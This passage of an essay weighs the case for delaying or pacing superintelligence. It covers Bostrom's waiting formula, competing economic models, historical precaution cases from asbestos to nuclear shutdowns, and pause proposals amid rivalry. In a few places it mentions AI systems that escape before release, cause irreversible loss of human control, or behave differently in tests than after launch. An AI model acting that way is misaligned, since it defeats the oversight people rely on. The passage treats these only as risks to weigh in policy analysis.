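If the starting risk p0 is above that level, the wait lasts ln(p0/p*) / k years. Bostrom derives the same formula in his appendix by differentiating life expectancy with respect to the launch date.

The table applies it to a starting risk of 50%.

| Rate at which risk falls (k) | Risk at which to launch | Wait | People who die during the wait | Chance of surviving both wait and launch |
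|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69% | None | None | 50% |
| 0.1 | 19% | 9.5 years | 21% | 64% |
| 0.5 | 4.6% | 4.8 years | 11% | 85% |

The longest delays are justified when safety research moves at an intermediate speed, because slow research saves too few people to make up for those who die during the wait, and fast research is soon finished. With a starting risk of 10%, only the fastest of the three rates justifies any delay, and that delay is only about a year and a half.

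Bostrom's tables use yearly percentage cuts in risk instead of k, so his figures differ slightly. A cut of 10% a year gives a wait of 9.4 years, and a cut of 50% gives 3.9. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year, he wrongly lists 14.3 years, but his formula gives 31.4.

A more serious problem is the death rate of 2.5% a year, which would mean 200 million deaths annually among eight billion people. Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day gives about 62 million a year, or 0.8%. His model spreads deaths evenly over time, but most of today's population will die decades from now. The formula depends on the death rate at the moment of launch, which for people now alive will rise as they age. With a death rate (m0) of 1%, the 9.5-year wait becomes about 18 years. So even if only existing people count, the basic model makes a delay of a decade or two look more harmful than it is.

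### Impatience, caution and tests

Bostrom then adds complications one at a time. The table shows the best wait for a starting risk of 50%, with each complication added to those above it.

| Assumptions | Risk falls 1% a year | Risk falls 10% a year | Risk falls 50% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic model | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years |
| Plus a 3% yearly discount on future life | 29.1 years | 11.3 years | 3.9 years |
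| Plus life twice as good after success | None | 6.7 years | 3.2 years |
| Plus aversion to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 3.6 years |

When safety research is slow, discounting future years can justify a much longer delay, because it reduces the present value of the long lives that success would bring. At 3% a year, an expected 1,400 years of life are worth about 33 years today, while the 40 years expected without the technology are worth about 18. If the only choice is between now and never, the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe falls from 97% to 44%. A better quality of life after success would offset part of this effect.

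Bostrom models risk aversion with a curve from health economics on which doubling the length of a life makes it about 67% more valuable. Someone with these preferences would refuse a coin toss between doubling their remaining life and dying at once, as most people presumably would. This is still mild risk aversion, and nobody has tested such curves on lives of several centuries.

Safety tests let developers decide whether to launch based on the results instead of choosing a date in advance. In Bostrom's model, the true risk starts at one of seven equally likely levels from 1% to 99%. Developers run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the chance of failing equals the risk at that moment. If superintelligence is available immediately, the average risk has fallen from 50% to 40% by the first test. The estimate then drops to about 24% if the system passes or rises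 to about 64% if it fails. Testing shortens the average wait in some of his scenarios and lengthens it in others, but people are better off on average in all of them. These gains depend on the system behaving in tests as it would after launch, which is already doubtful for current models.

A longer delay is worthwhile for people with more years left to live. If the risk starts at 50% and k is 0.1, the formula gives a wait of 13 years for someone with 60 years left and less than a month for someone with 10. Bostrom argues that giving priority to the worst-off therefore means launching earlier, since the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait. The opposite follows if a life is complete at about 70, because the young then have the most to lose. He rejects that view, partly because of a study in which more than two-thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would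 give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study supports his claim that old people value their time, but it is weaker evidence that they would risk it.

### Why pause at the end?

Bostrom would put most of any delay after superintelligence is ready but before its general release. He expects safety research to speed up then, since researchers can study the actual system and use it to help them. In his illustrations, the risk falls at 70% a year for the first three or four months and at 25% a year for the next twelve, which together roughly halve it. The decline then slows to 5% or 10% a year, and later to 2%.

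If superintelligence is five years away, the starting risk is 50% and safety work reduces it by 5% a year until then, the best pause lasts 1.3 years. If society could also choose how fast to develop superintelligence, it should build the system immediately and then pause for 1.3 years, because a year of safety work achieves more once the system exists. Bostrom's summary is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". At a starting risk of 80%, the best launch date is instead 2.2 years after the system would have been ready anyway.

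This advice combines the fast development accelerationists want with the late pause their opponents want, but it depends on rates of progress that Bostrom chose as illustrations. It also assumes that the finished system is harmless until its release. Pausing late is less attractive if the system can escape or others can steal it, and competitors may be close behind at that point.

### Objections and replies

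In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Haggstrom first objects that Bostrom's calculation leaves out future generations. Bostrom openly acknowledges this, but Haggstrom thinks the acknowledgment lets Bostrom distance himself from a reckless conclusion that policymakers may still adopt. Haggstrom holds Bostrom responsible for what he chooses to study now and what he postpones.

When readers online made similar complaints, Bostrom replied that he did not consider the viewpoint of existing people the correct one overall. He thinks it may be one part of a more plausible moral view, and that it helps to work out what each part implies. This is a fair defence of the research but a weaker one of his comparison with risky surgery, which fits individuals but not humanity.

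One of these readers imagined earlier generations applying the same reasoning and gambling everything on faint hopes of immortality. Under the formula, a gamble is worth taking only if the chance of success is above about 3%, which excludes the faintest hopes. But if people in 1800 had faced a 5% chance of living 1,400 years and a 95% chance of extinction, the formula would have favoured the gamble, and probably nobody would be alive now.

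Existing people care not only about how long they live but also about their children doing well and humanity continuing. Bostrom replies that concern for children favours waiting, while concern for ageing parents favours speed, so the two may roughly cancel out. His reply covers only relatives who are already alive. Another reader rebuilt the model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. In the example with a 50% risk and k at 0.1, even this modest sacrifice would extend the wait from 9.5 years to about 20 and cut the risk at launch from 19% to 7%.

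Haggstrom suspects, without citing a survey, that most people would refuse even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe for a chance to live a thousand years. People do accept larger risks from surgery, but usually because they are already ill. He also wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches superintelligence. Bostrom does not discuss consent in his paper. His general reply is that one can analyse the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it, much as a doctor can explain an operation that only the patient may authorise. Unlike an operation on one patient, though, launching superintelligence would affect everyone, and no one person can consent to that for everyone else.

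Bostrom also assumes that success gives everyone a very long life from the day of the launch, with no clinical trials and no people who cannot afford the treatment. If only one person in ten received it, the now-or-never limit would fall from 97% to 77%. He accepts that medicine might achieve much of this without superintelligence, in which case a longer delay would be best. In the scenario with a five-year approach and an 80% risk, cutting death rates to the level of healthy 20-year-olds before the launch extends the best pause from 2.2 years to 7.4. But he does not estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, so the possibility has no effect on his main results.

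### Counting future generations

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom had reached nearly the opposite conclusion. He argued that humanity could eventually settle other star systems and support vast numbers of people, so every year of delay wastes an enormous number of possible lives. But the galaxies will last for billions of years, and 10 million years is only 1% of a billion. Reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is therefore worth a delay of more than 10 million years. The paper's key assumption is that a possible future life counts as much as an existing one.

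*Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating* identifies this paper as the basis for the view that AI needs a different kind of analysis from housing policy or medicine. People who reject the assumption can treat AI more like other policies, but they still have to count the eight billion people alive today. Counting them is enough to justify waiting in many of Bostrom's newer examples.

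The waiting formula also works for humanity as a whole if m0 is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than AI and a successful launch ends that danger. If this chance is 0.1% and k is 0.1, the launch should wait until the risk of disaster falls to about 1%, which takes 39 years from a starting risk of 50%. This is longer than the 9.5-year wait for existing people because humanity is less likely to go extinct soon than its members are to die soon.

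### Growth as the benefit

The economist Charles Jones values AI mainly for making people richer. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), AI raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of extinction in each year of use. Society decides how long to use it before stopping for good. It should stop when

value of a year of life / yearly consumption = growth rate / yearly extinction risk

The right side is 10. Jones starts the left side at 6, meaning that people value a year of life at six times what they consume in a year. As they get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and survival matters more, so the left side rises until it reaches 10.

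How fast it rises depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should run AI for 40 years, which raises consumption 55-fold and carries a 33% chance of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after about four and a half years, with consumption 57% higher and a 4% chance of extinction. Economists commonly use both values of γ.

Bostrom and Jones disagree so much partly because extra goods add less to a rich person's life than an extra century of living might. According to Bostrom, the total risk worth accepting in Jones's model becomes much larger once AI lowers death rates. Someone who expects AI to bring mostly cheaper goods and services should therefore accept far less risk than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

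### Does speed reduce the danger?

Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) separate risk that builds up over time from risk that comes with each advance. Suppose a society must pass through a dangerous stage of technology, with a 1% chance of extinction each year. The total risk is about 18% if the stage lasts 20 years, but about 10% if progress is twice as fast. If the danger instead comes from each new invention, faster progress changes only when people face it.

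On this account, acceleration usually lowers the total risk of extinction. It shortens the time spent at each level of technology and makes people richer sooner, so they are willing to sacrifice more consumption for safety. This may be the best accelerationist argument for people who care mainly about humanity's survival, because it doesn't require them to accept a higher risk of extinction in exchange for growth. It depends on safety keeping pace with technology. If safety research needs calendar time, a society that moves faster reaches each invention less prepared. This happens in Bostrom's model, where the danger comes entirely from the launch and falls with every year of work.

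### When nobody knows how productive safety research is

All these waiting times depend on k, which nobody has measured. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) studies a regulator who must set the rules without knowing k. The regulator promises that the chance of catastrophe in any month will stay below a ceiling, and that no stage of development will arrive more than 12 months late, because a longer delay could let a rival overtake.

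Gan's figures come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, AI goes from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at nearly everything in 18 months, with a 75% chance of an irreversible loss of human control. By the end of that period, the monthly danger without new safety knowledge is 57 times the ceiling, so safety research must halve it 5.8 times. A company that used all its computing power for safety would need about 2.9 months for each halving, or 17 months in all. It has 30 months, the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, no rule can keep the danger within the ceiling without exceeding the permitted delay.

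Under one policy that comes close to this limit, the company does only safety research for the first year. Computing power quadruples in that time, so the company can then repeat the original development schedule with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and use the rest for safety. The company can keep both promises if safety research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. At that level, the chance of catastrophe is 8%. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services.

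Gan chose the productivity figure to match the AI Futures Project's guess that strict safety rules would lower the risk from 75% to 40%. In Bostrom's terms, that makes k about 1, twice the fastest rate in the first table. Starting from a 75% risk, the best delay under Bostrom's formula would then be about three and a half years, far longer than the rival allows. Many forecasters put the risk of catastrophe well below 75%, but Gan finds that a lower figure does not change the limits on what a regulator can promise, provided the ceiling falls in proportion.

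Gan and Bostrom also disagree about when to pause. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. No later pause does better, because early safety knowledge protects every later model and a company that pauses late already has a dangerous model running. A late start is clearly better only if stronger models make safety research more productive and early knowledge also becomes outdated. If productivity triples and half the knowledge is lost, the best pause begins after about nine months, but it only reduces the risk to 27%, compared with 30% for a pause at the start. Bostrom's late pause looks better in his model because he assumes a finished system does no harm while researchers study it.

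### Which inputs matter most

The last table changes one assumption of Bostrom's basic model at a time, again from a 50% risk.

| Assumption | Wait if k = 0.01 | Wait if k = 0.1 | Wait if k = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's basic model | None | 9.5 years | 4.8 years |
| 1% of people die each year before launch, instead of 2.5% | 7 years | 18 years | 7 years |
| Success adds 20 years of life, instead of 1,360 | 74 years | 20 years | 7 years |
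| Only humanity's survival counts, with a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes | 170 years | 39 years | 11 years |

People with very different values can agree on a wait of roughly five to eleven years if safety research is fast, but their answers range from no wait to 170 years if it is slow. Extending lifespans from 1,400 years to unlimited would shorten the 9.5-year wait only to 9.2 years.

About 62 million people, or 0.8% of the world's population, die each year. If superintelligence could have saved all of them and a catastrophe would kill everyone, a one-year delay would save more existing people than it would lose only by lowering the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.8 percentage points. A year of safety work would have to reduce a 10% risk to about 9.2%, or a 1% risk to about 0.2%.

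## What does the record of past technologies show?

Models of delay rely on guesses about numbers such as how quickly safety research reduces a danger. With older technologies, researchers have had decades to measure the effects of haste and caution, but their measurements are patchy, and many of the researchers had taken a side.

### Three missed hazards

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (two volumes, 2001 and 2013) is the best-known collection of case studies of missed hazards. Three of its cases show how long a society can take to act.

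| Hazard | First clear warning | First limits | Later action | Estimated harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asbestos | 1898 | 1931, in Britain | British ban in 1999 | 250,000 to 400,000 deaths in the EU over about 35 years |
| Leaded petrol | 1922 | Early 1970s | End of American use in 1995 | A large part of the 824 million IQ points that Americans lost to lead |
| Ozone-destroying chemicals | 1974 | Late 1970s, in a few countries | Worldwide treaty in 1987 | An ozone layer that will recover about 20 years later than it could have |

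In 1898 the British factory inspector Lucy Deane reported that the sharp particles in asbestos dust were injuring workers. *Asbestos*, by Gee and Greenberg, describes the century that followed. A government study in 1930 found scarred lungs in 66% of people who had worked with asbestos for at least 20 years. Britain then introduced dust controls, but inspectors brought only two prosecutions between 1931 and 1968. In 1955 researchers established that asbestos exposure carried a high risk of lung cancer. In 1960 others linked asbestos to mesothelioma, a cancer that usually kills within a year and can result from a few months' exposure.

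The hundred-year gap overstates the delay, because it runs from the first warning about asbestos to the last measure against it, and nobody in 1898 knew that asbestos caused cancer. But by 1965 most experts accepted its link with mesothelioma, and a study for Greenpeace estimated that a Dutch ban in that year, instead of 1993, would have spared 34,000 of an expected 52,600 victims.

Asbestos diseases take 10 to 40 years to appear, and factories were gradually getting less dusty. Manufacturers could therefore always blame the latest deaths on past conditions and say that current conditions were safe, and nobody could prove them wrong for another twenty years. Asbestos also had benefits, especially in fire protection. In 1967 the medical journal *The Lancet* called it "often irreplaceable", although American oil refineries had been using mineral wool instead since the 1940s.

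General Motors wanted a petrol additive to stop its engines knocking, and both lead and alcohol worked. Needleman and Gee argue in *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* that the company chose lead because it was more profitable. When the US Surgeon General asked about the danger in 1922, the company's chemist Thomas Midgley replied that the average street would probably be free of detectable lead, though he admitted that nobody had done any experiments. For the next four decades, nearly all the research came from the industry or from scientists it paid.

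Governments began to limit the lead in petrol in the early 1970s, partly because it ruined the catalytic converters that new cars needed to meet pollution rules. The average lead level in American children's blood fell from 13.7 micrograms per decilitre in 1976 to 2.0 in 2000. McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, estimate that more than 170 million living Americans had high exposure as young children. They also estimate that by 2015 lead had lowered Americans' IQ by a total of about 824 million points, or roughly 2.6 per person. Paint, pipes and food cans also contributed to this exposure.

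Midgley also helped to develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were introduced as a safer alternative to refrigerants that were poisonous or could catch fire. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet radiation. The United States, Canada and a few Nordic countries soon stopped using them in most spray cans, and governments agreed on worldwide limits in the Montreal Protocol of 1987.

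Thirteen years was quick compared with the response to lead or asbestos. Willi, Ravishankara and colleagues (2021), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Environment*, calculated that the ozone layer would have recovered about 20 years sooner if the world had switched in 1975 to substitutes, which were mostly available by then. But the hole over Antarctica would still have formed, because people had used so much of these long-lived chemicals before the warning.

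### How common are false alarms?

Critics of precaution reply that regulators who act on every warning will restrict many harmless things. Hansen and Tickner tested this claim in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, part of the 2013 volume. They searched the literature and interviewed experts, and found 88 cases that somebody had described as needless regulation. Only four met their definition of a false alarm, which required that regulators had taken measures against a suspected risk and that later evidence gave at least 67% confidence that the risk did not exist.

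| Hansen and Tickner's verdict | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm without regulation | 11 | The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) |
| Critics looked at only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

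From 1977, American law required a warning on saccharin, a sweetener that caused bladder cancer in rats. Scientists later found that it does not cause the cancer in people. The FDA was also slow to let companies kill germs in food with radiation.

In the other two cases, the government promoted something instead of restricting it. The US Department of Agriculture encouraged farmers to plant extra maize in 1971 because it feared that a crop disease would be as severe as the year before. In 1976, after a soldier with a new strain of swine flu died, President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population. About 40 million people were vaccinated, but no epidemic came. Roughly one in 100,000 to 200,000 of those vaccinated developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare disease of the nerves, compared with fewer than one in a million other people. One adviser had suggested making the vaccine and storing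 it until the flu reappeared, but officials thought distribution would then take too long.

The review shows that critics have called many real dangers false alarms, but not that false alarms are rare. If all 32 uncertain cases turned out to be harmless and regulators had restricted each of them, the share of false alarms would rise from about 5% to 41%. A restriction can keep a case uncertain, because a company that can't sell a product has little reason to pay for more safety studies.

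The definition also leaves out false alarms that do harm without any regulation. No government banned the MMR vaccine, but after a small study in 1998 suggested a link with autism, many British parents refused it. In 2012 and 2013, more than 1,000 people caught measles in an outbreak around Swansea. The 88 cases are also mostly chemicals and health scares that people wrote about at the time, so they would not include a drug that a company abandoned because approval would cost too much.

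### American drug approvals after 1962

In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman tried to estimate how many new drugs a 1962 US law had prevented. Since 1938 companies had needed to show the FDA that a new drug was safe, and the 1962 law also required them to prove that it worked. Using data from earlier years, Peltzman predicted that about 40 new drugs a year would have appeared without the change, but companies introduced only about 16. He also found little evidence that the law had kept useless drugs off the market, since doctors had apparently avoided most of them already. He concluded that the law cost patients as much as a 5% to 10% tax on all their medicines.

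Later researchers found that the law explained only part of the fall. The number of new drugs had already dropped steeply before Congress acted in October 1962. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas compared the United States with Britain, which had looser rules. During the 1960s the number of new drugs per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. They still concluded that the law had roughly doubled the cost of developing a drug. There is stronger evidence against Peltzman's other finding. The FDA reviewed about 3,400 products approved between 1938 and 1962 and judged more than 1,000 of them ineffective.

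Congress passed the law because of thalidomide, a sedative that a West German company began selling in 1957. Many pregnant women took it for morning sickness, and it caused severe malformations in more than 10,000 children around the world, several thousand of them West German. The United States, with more than three times West Germany's population, had about 17 known cases, because the FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey repeatedly refused to approve the drug without better evidence.

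Kelsey kept thalidomide off the market under the 1938 law, so the case justifies safety testing before sale but not the additional rule Peltzman criticised. Her main early worry was nerve damage, and she had no evidence of birth defects when she first rejected the drug. A general demand for evidence can therefore protect people from a harm the regulator has not foreseen, which is hard to do by banning only known dangers.

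Delays in introducing new drugs have also harmed people. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated in the 1970s that practolol, a heart drug available in Britain, could save 10,000 American lives a year. The manufacturer withdrew practolol from general use after it damaged some patients' eyes and abdomens. But related drugs, called beta blockers, did prevent deaths after heart attacks, and Americans waited years longer than Europeans for several of them.

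The best evidence that an agency can be too slow comes from a later reform, under which drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that allow the FDA to hire more reviewers, and in return the agency aims to meet review deadlines. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that faster approval had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most 56,000 had been lost to drugs that later proved unsafe. But in the same year, Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. Extra staff can speed up a review without lowering the standard of proof, but rushing to meet a deadline may lower it in practice.

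### Deaths after nuclear shutdowns

After the accident at Japan's Fukushima nuclear plant in March 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors within months, and the last three in 2023. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data to estimate how other power plants would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. In a 2019 version of their paper, they estimated that the extra air pollution caused about 1,100 deaths a year. In the final version, from 2022, they estimated the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly because of such deaths.

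The figure comes from multiplying the extra pollution by its usual effect on mortality, so nobody can identify these victims. But it would have to be far too high for the closures to be justified on safety grounds. To prevent as many deaths as they are estimated to have caused, the closures would have had to avert accidents that kill 11,000 people every ten years. A group of United Nations agencies expected the 1986 Chernobyl disaster to eventually kill up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people. Other estimates are higher, but Germany had never had an accident anything close to Chernobyl.

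Japan had stopped all its reactors by May 2012, after the Fukushima accident. Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi studied 21 cities with 28% of the population. They found that imported fuel made electricity more expensive, so people used less of it and more of them died in cold weather. They estimated at least 1,280 additional deaths from 2011 to 2014. If the rest of the country reacted in the same way, the total was about 4,600. The Japanese government has attributed one death to radiation from the accident, although the evacuation killed more than 1,000 people, many of them old or ill.

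These studies are strong evidence that a precaution can kill more people than the danger it addresses. They apply less well to countries that would replace reactors with cleaner energy. Caution was also not the only reason reactors went unbuilt. Critics often blame it for the long halt in American construction after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, but Hansen and Tickner point out that power companies had already postponed 122 of 191 projects and cancelled nine by late 1975. Borrowing had become expensive, and demand for electricity was growing more slowly than expected. Safety rules did add to construction costs, so the economic explanation overlaps with the one that blames caution.

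### Genetically modified crops

Golden rice contains added genes that make it produce beta-carotene, which the body turns into vitamin A. Vitamin A deficiency blinds and kills many children in poor countries. In 2014 the economists Justus Wesseler and David Zilberman estimated that India had lost at least 1.4 million years of healthy life over a decade by not approving the rice. In a later study, Wesseler and other colleagues estimated that Kenya could have saved between 440 and 4,000 lives by adopting insect-resistant maize in 2006.

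The estimate for India assumes that golden rice was ready for farmers in 2002. The anthropologist Glenn Davis Stone and the development researcher Dominic Glover dispute this. They argue that breeders were still struggling to produce varieties with good yields more than ten years later, so opponents of the crop were not the main cause of the delay. Responsibility is clearer in the Philippines, where regulators allowed farmers to grow golden rice in 2021 but a court withdrew the permit in 2024, citing a lack of scientific certainty about its safety.

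Most of the evidence suggests that genetically modified crops have done little harm. In 2016 the US National Academies found no sign that food from them was riskier to eat than other food. Wilhelm Klümper and Matin Qaim combined 147 studies in 2014 and found that modified crops had raised yields by 22% and reduced pesticide use by 37% on average. The Nature Institute quotes a warning in the European Environment Agency's 2013 volume that these crops could be "a late lessons case in the making". That warning has not come true for human health, but some environmental worries were justified, since heavy use of one weedkiller on resistant crops has produced weeds that it no longer kills.

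### The early commercial internet

Thierer and other supporters of permissionless innovation often cite the internet as their best example. A 1996 American law protected websites from most lawsuits over what their users post. The following year the Clinton administration announced that the private sector should lead and that governments should avoid unnecessary restrictions on online trade. American companies went on to dominate much of the world's internet.

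Digital services have large benefits even though many are free. In experiments published in 2019, Erik Brynjolfsson, Avinash Collis and Felix Eggers asked Americans how much they would have to be paid to give up certain services. The median answer for search engines was about $17,500 a year.

It is less certain how much of this success came from permissive rules. The United States also had publicly funded research, many investors willing to take risks and a huge market with one main language. China built internet companies of similar size under strict state control. The 1996 law also went beyond leaving websites alone by giving them a protection that newspapers and broadcasters did not have.

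There is also evidence that social media has done harm. Facebook opened to American colleges one after another between 2004 and 2006, which allowed Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin to compare students who had it with students who didn't have it yet. Students' mental health got worse after Facebook arrived. In another study, Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues offered students money to leave TikTok for four weeks. On average the students wanted $59 to leave if everyone else stayed, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, themselves included, to leave. Many of them used TikTok mainly because others did, so a product's popularity does not prove that people are better off with it.

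Permissionless innovation is supposed to deal with problems as they appear. With social media this took a long time. In December 2025, almost 22 years after Facebook began, Australia became the first country to bar children under 16 from having accounts.

### Why nobody can simply count the cases

Counting the mistakes on each side would not reliably show which kind is more common, because each side has chosen its own examples. Every case in the European Environment Agency's first volume was a missed hazard. Hansen and Tickner report that its editors invited industry to submit examples of false alarms and received no suitable ones. Some contributors had also been involved in the events they described. Herbert Needleman, who co-wrote the chapter on lead, did some of the research on children's IQ that turned opinion against lead. His co-author David Gee, who also wrote about asbestos, had been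 a trade union's safety adviser. Their involvement makes the cases a poor sample, though it does not make their facts wrong.

The critics' lists have the same weakness. To find out how often warnings are right, researchers would need to follow every warning from a particular period, including forgotten ones, to its outcome, and none of these studies did that.

Successful precautions are also hard to measure, because the harm never happens. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the Montreal Protocol would prevent more than 280 million cases of skin cancer in the United States, according to Willi and colleagues. Slides from the Collaborative on Health and the Environment (2013) give a United Nations figure of 20 million. The two estimates may cover different periods and places, but they show how much the result depends on the model. Inventions that were never made are even harder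 to count. Peltzman estimated that about 24 drugs a year were missing, but could not say which diseases they would have treated.

Each side believes that the victims it worries about get less attention than the other side's. The European Environment Agency says that the costs of prevention are usually tangible and immediate, while the costs of inaction are vaguer and come later. The FDA's critics argue nearly the opposite, stressing how visible the victims of a bad drug are. Each description fits its own side's examples. Mesothelioma may appear forty years after a worker breathes asbestos dust, while thalidomide injuries were visible at birth.

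The historical record also could not include a technology that caused human extinction, however dangerous past technologies were, because nobody would have survived to write about it. Even without this problem, the lack of an extinction would be weak evidence that past technologies were safe. If each of fifty technologies had carried a 1% risk of extinction, humanity would still have had about a 60% chance of surviving them all.

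### What one can infer about AI

Past cases are useful mainly for judging particular measures. They cannot provide a probability that AI will cause a catastrophe, and they do not show that either precaution or acceleration is the right default for every technology.

The drawbacks of a restriction depend largely on what people use instead. CFCs in spray cans were cheap to replace because other propellants existed. Closing Germany's nuclear reactors caused deaths because coal replaced much of their power. A ban on AI in one sensitive task, such as loan decisions, would leave banks with the methods they used before. A pause in developing more advanced AI would leave people with today's models, but there may be no other way to get the cures or discoveries that better models could bring. Anyone who proposes a restriction should therefore say what would replace the technology and how dangerous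 the replacement is.

Asbestos researchers were always studying the effects of older, dustier factories, and AI researchers have a similar problem with a technology that changes faster. A study of how a chatbot affects teenagers may take several years, and by then its users will have moved to a different model. A lack of evidence against the newest model is therefore not very reassuring. Equally, a fault in an old model does not prove that its successor has it. PreventionWeb's summary of the 2013 volume warns that new technologies now spread faster than societies can understand and respond to their risks, and AI has spread faster than most.

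The history of leaded petrol is a reason to give outside researchers early funding and access to AI models. The industry controlled the research for forty years, and the evidence changed soon after independent scientists began studying the fuel. The FDA approved useful drugs sooner once it had more reviewers, so an AI regulator with enough skilled staff could also make decisions faster without demanding less proof of safety.

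CFCs are the strongest case against waiting for clear evidence of harm before acting. The chemicals already in use made the ozone hole unavoidable before anyone had seen it. If some AI risk builds up in the same way, for instance through copies of a dangerous model that nobody can take back, a government that waits for the first disaster may only be able to limit the damage. Researchers can show in advance that a risk builds up this way, as Molina and Rowland did using chemistry, but for most of the feared AI catastrophes nobody yet has a theory as well tested as theirs.

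## Can AI development be slowed while rivals race?

A government or company may accept the case for delay and still fear that a rival will use the time to overtake it. This fear helped defeat the Baruch plan for atomic weapons, and in 2026 it was the main objection to slowing AI. The strength of the objection depends partly on the extent of the proposed slowdown.

### From a worldwide ban to no new limits

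Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute make the strictest well-known demand. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone. They want a treaty that outlaws research into more efficient ways of building AI and puts powerful AI chips under international monitoring, which would apply to anyone with as few as nine of the best chips of 2024. Member countries would have to be willing to bomb a data centre that violated the treaty.

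In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a statement that opposed developing superintelligence but not other AI. Companies could still develop AI that reads scans or drives cars, but somebody would have to decide when a general-purpose model was getting too close to superintelligence. In the institute's own poll, 64% of respondents agreed with the statement and 5% preferred the status quo.

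The institute had also organised the March 2023 letter that asked for a six-month pause. The letter, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, said that confidence in a system's safety should "increase with the magnitude of a system's potential effects". Rudner had made the same point about evidence in 1953. No leading company paused, and Elon Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company that year.

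*Coordinated Pausing* proposes that developers pause in response to test results instead of on a set date. If tests show that a model has a sufficiently dangerous ability, its developer would stop work on it, and competitors would stop similar work. The paper cites a survey of 51 experts in which 93% agreed that leading companies should pause in such a case. The experts might have agreed less about which abilities are sufficiently dangerous.

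A milder proposal is to pace AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), the chief executive of Anthropic, writes that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". He wants companies to take longer over making each model safe. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, takes a more permissive position. He said "we don't need any new laws", according to Huamani (2026) in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry*. Effective accelerationists would go further and speed AI up.

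| Demand | What it would stop | What would end it |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky and Soares, 2025 | Work towards superintelligence anywhere, and unmonitored use of powerful chips | No set date or test |
| October 2025 statement | Development of superintelligence | Broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable, and strong public support |
| March 2023 letter | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | The end of a period of at least six months |
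| *Coordinated Pausing* | Work on models with dangerous abilities | Evidence that developers can manage the danger |
| Amodei's proposed law, November 2026 | Use of a new model to improve its successor | The end of a waiting period of 60 to 90 days |
| Huang, September 2026 | Nothing new | Not applicable |

A pause with a fixed end date expires even if the danger remains, while a ban that requires scientific consensus to lift could last as long as enough scientists object.

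### The argument from competition

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". Powerful AI needs little more than data and computing power, he argued, so if one company held back, others would build it nearly as fast. If every company in the democracies held back, he argued, authoritarian countries would carry on, and nobody had a way to make them stop.

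This argument claims both that restraint is useless and that it is dangerous. Restraint is useless if a rival reaches the same point at the same time anyway. Ogburn's list of simultaneous inventions supports the idea that somebody will build a technology, but not that it will arrive on the same date whatever the leaders do. Followers also learn from leaders. According to Willison (2026), Amodei called in July for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation operations", in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. If Chinese companies rely on copying to keep up, a slower American leader would slow them too, so this complaint weakens Amodei's earlier argument.

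Restraint is dangerous if it lets a worse government win the race. However, a government gains lasting power from superintelligence only if it can control the system. If nobody can, it makes little difference whose laboratory loses control first. Someone who fears both outcomes has to compare the chance that a rival would dominate the world with the chance that racing would leave nobody in control of the system.

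Even in January, Amodei left room for what he called a slight moderation. He argued that if the United States denied China advanced chips and the machines for making them, democracies would gain a few years' lead, which they could use to build AI more carefully. By late 2026 the best Chinese models were only months behind the American ones, although a shortage of chips could widen the gap. A lead of months allows a delay of a few weeks, but not the "extra year or two" that Amodei now thinks could greatly reduce the danger, unless China slowed down as well.

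### Two payoff tables

A simple game shows when rivals can restrain themselves. Suppose that countries A and B each choose to slow down or race. If both make the same choice and no disaster occurs, each gets 50. If only one races and no disaster occurs, it gets 80 and the other gets 20. If a disaster occurs, each loses 100. A disaster can't happen if both slow down, and it is equally likely whether one or both race.

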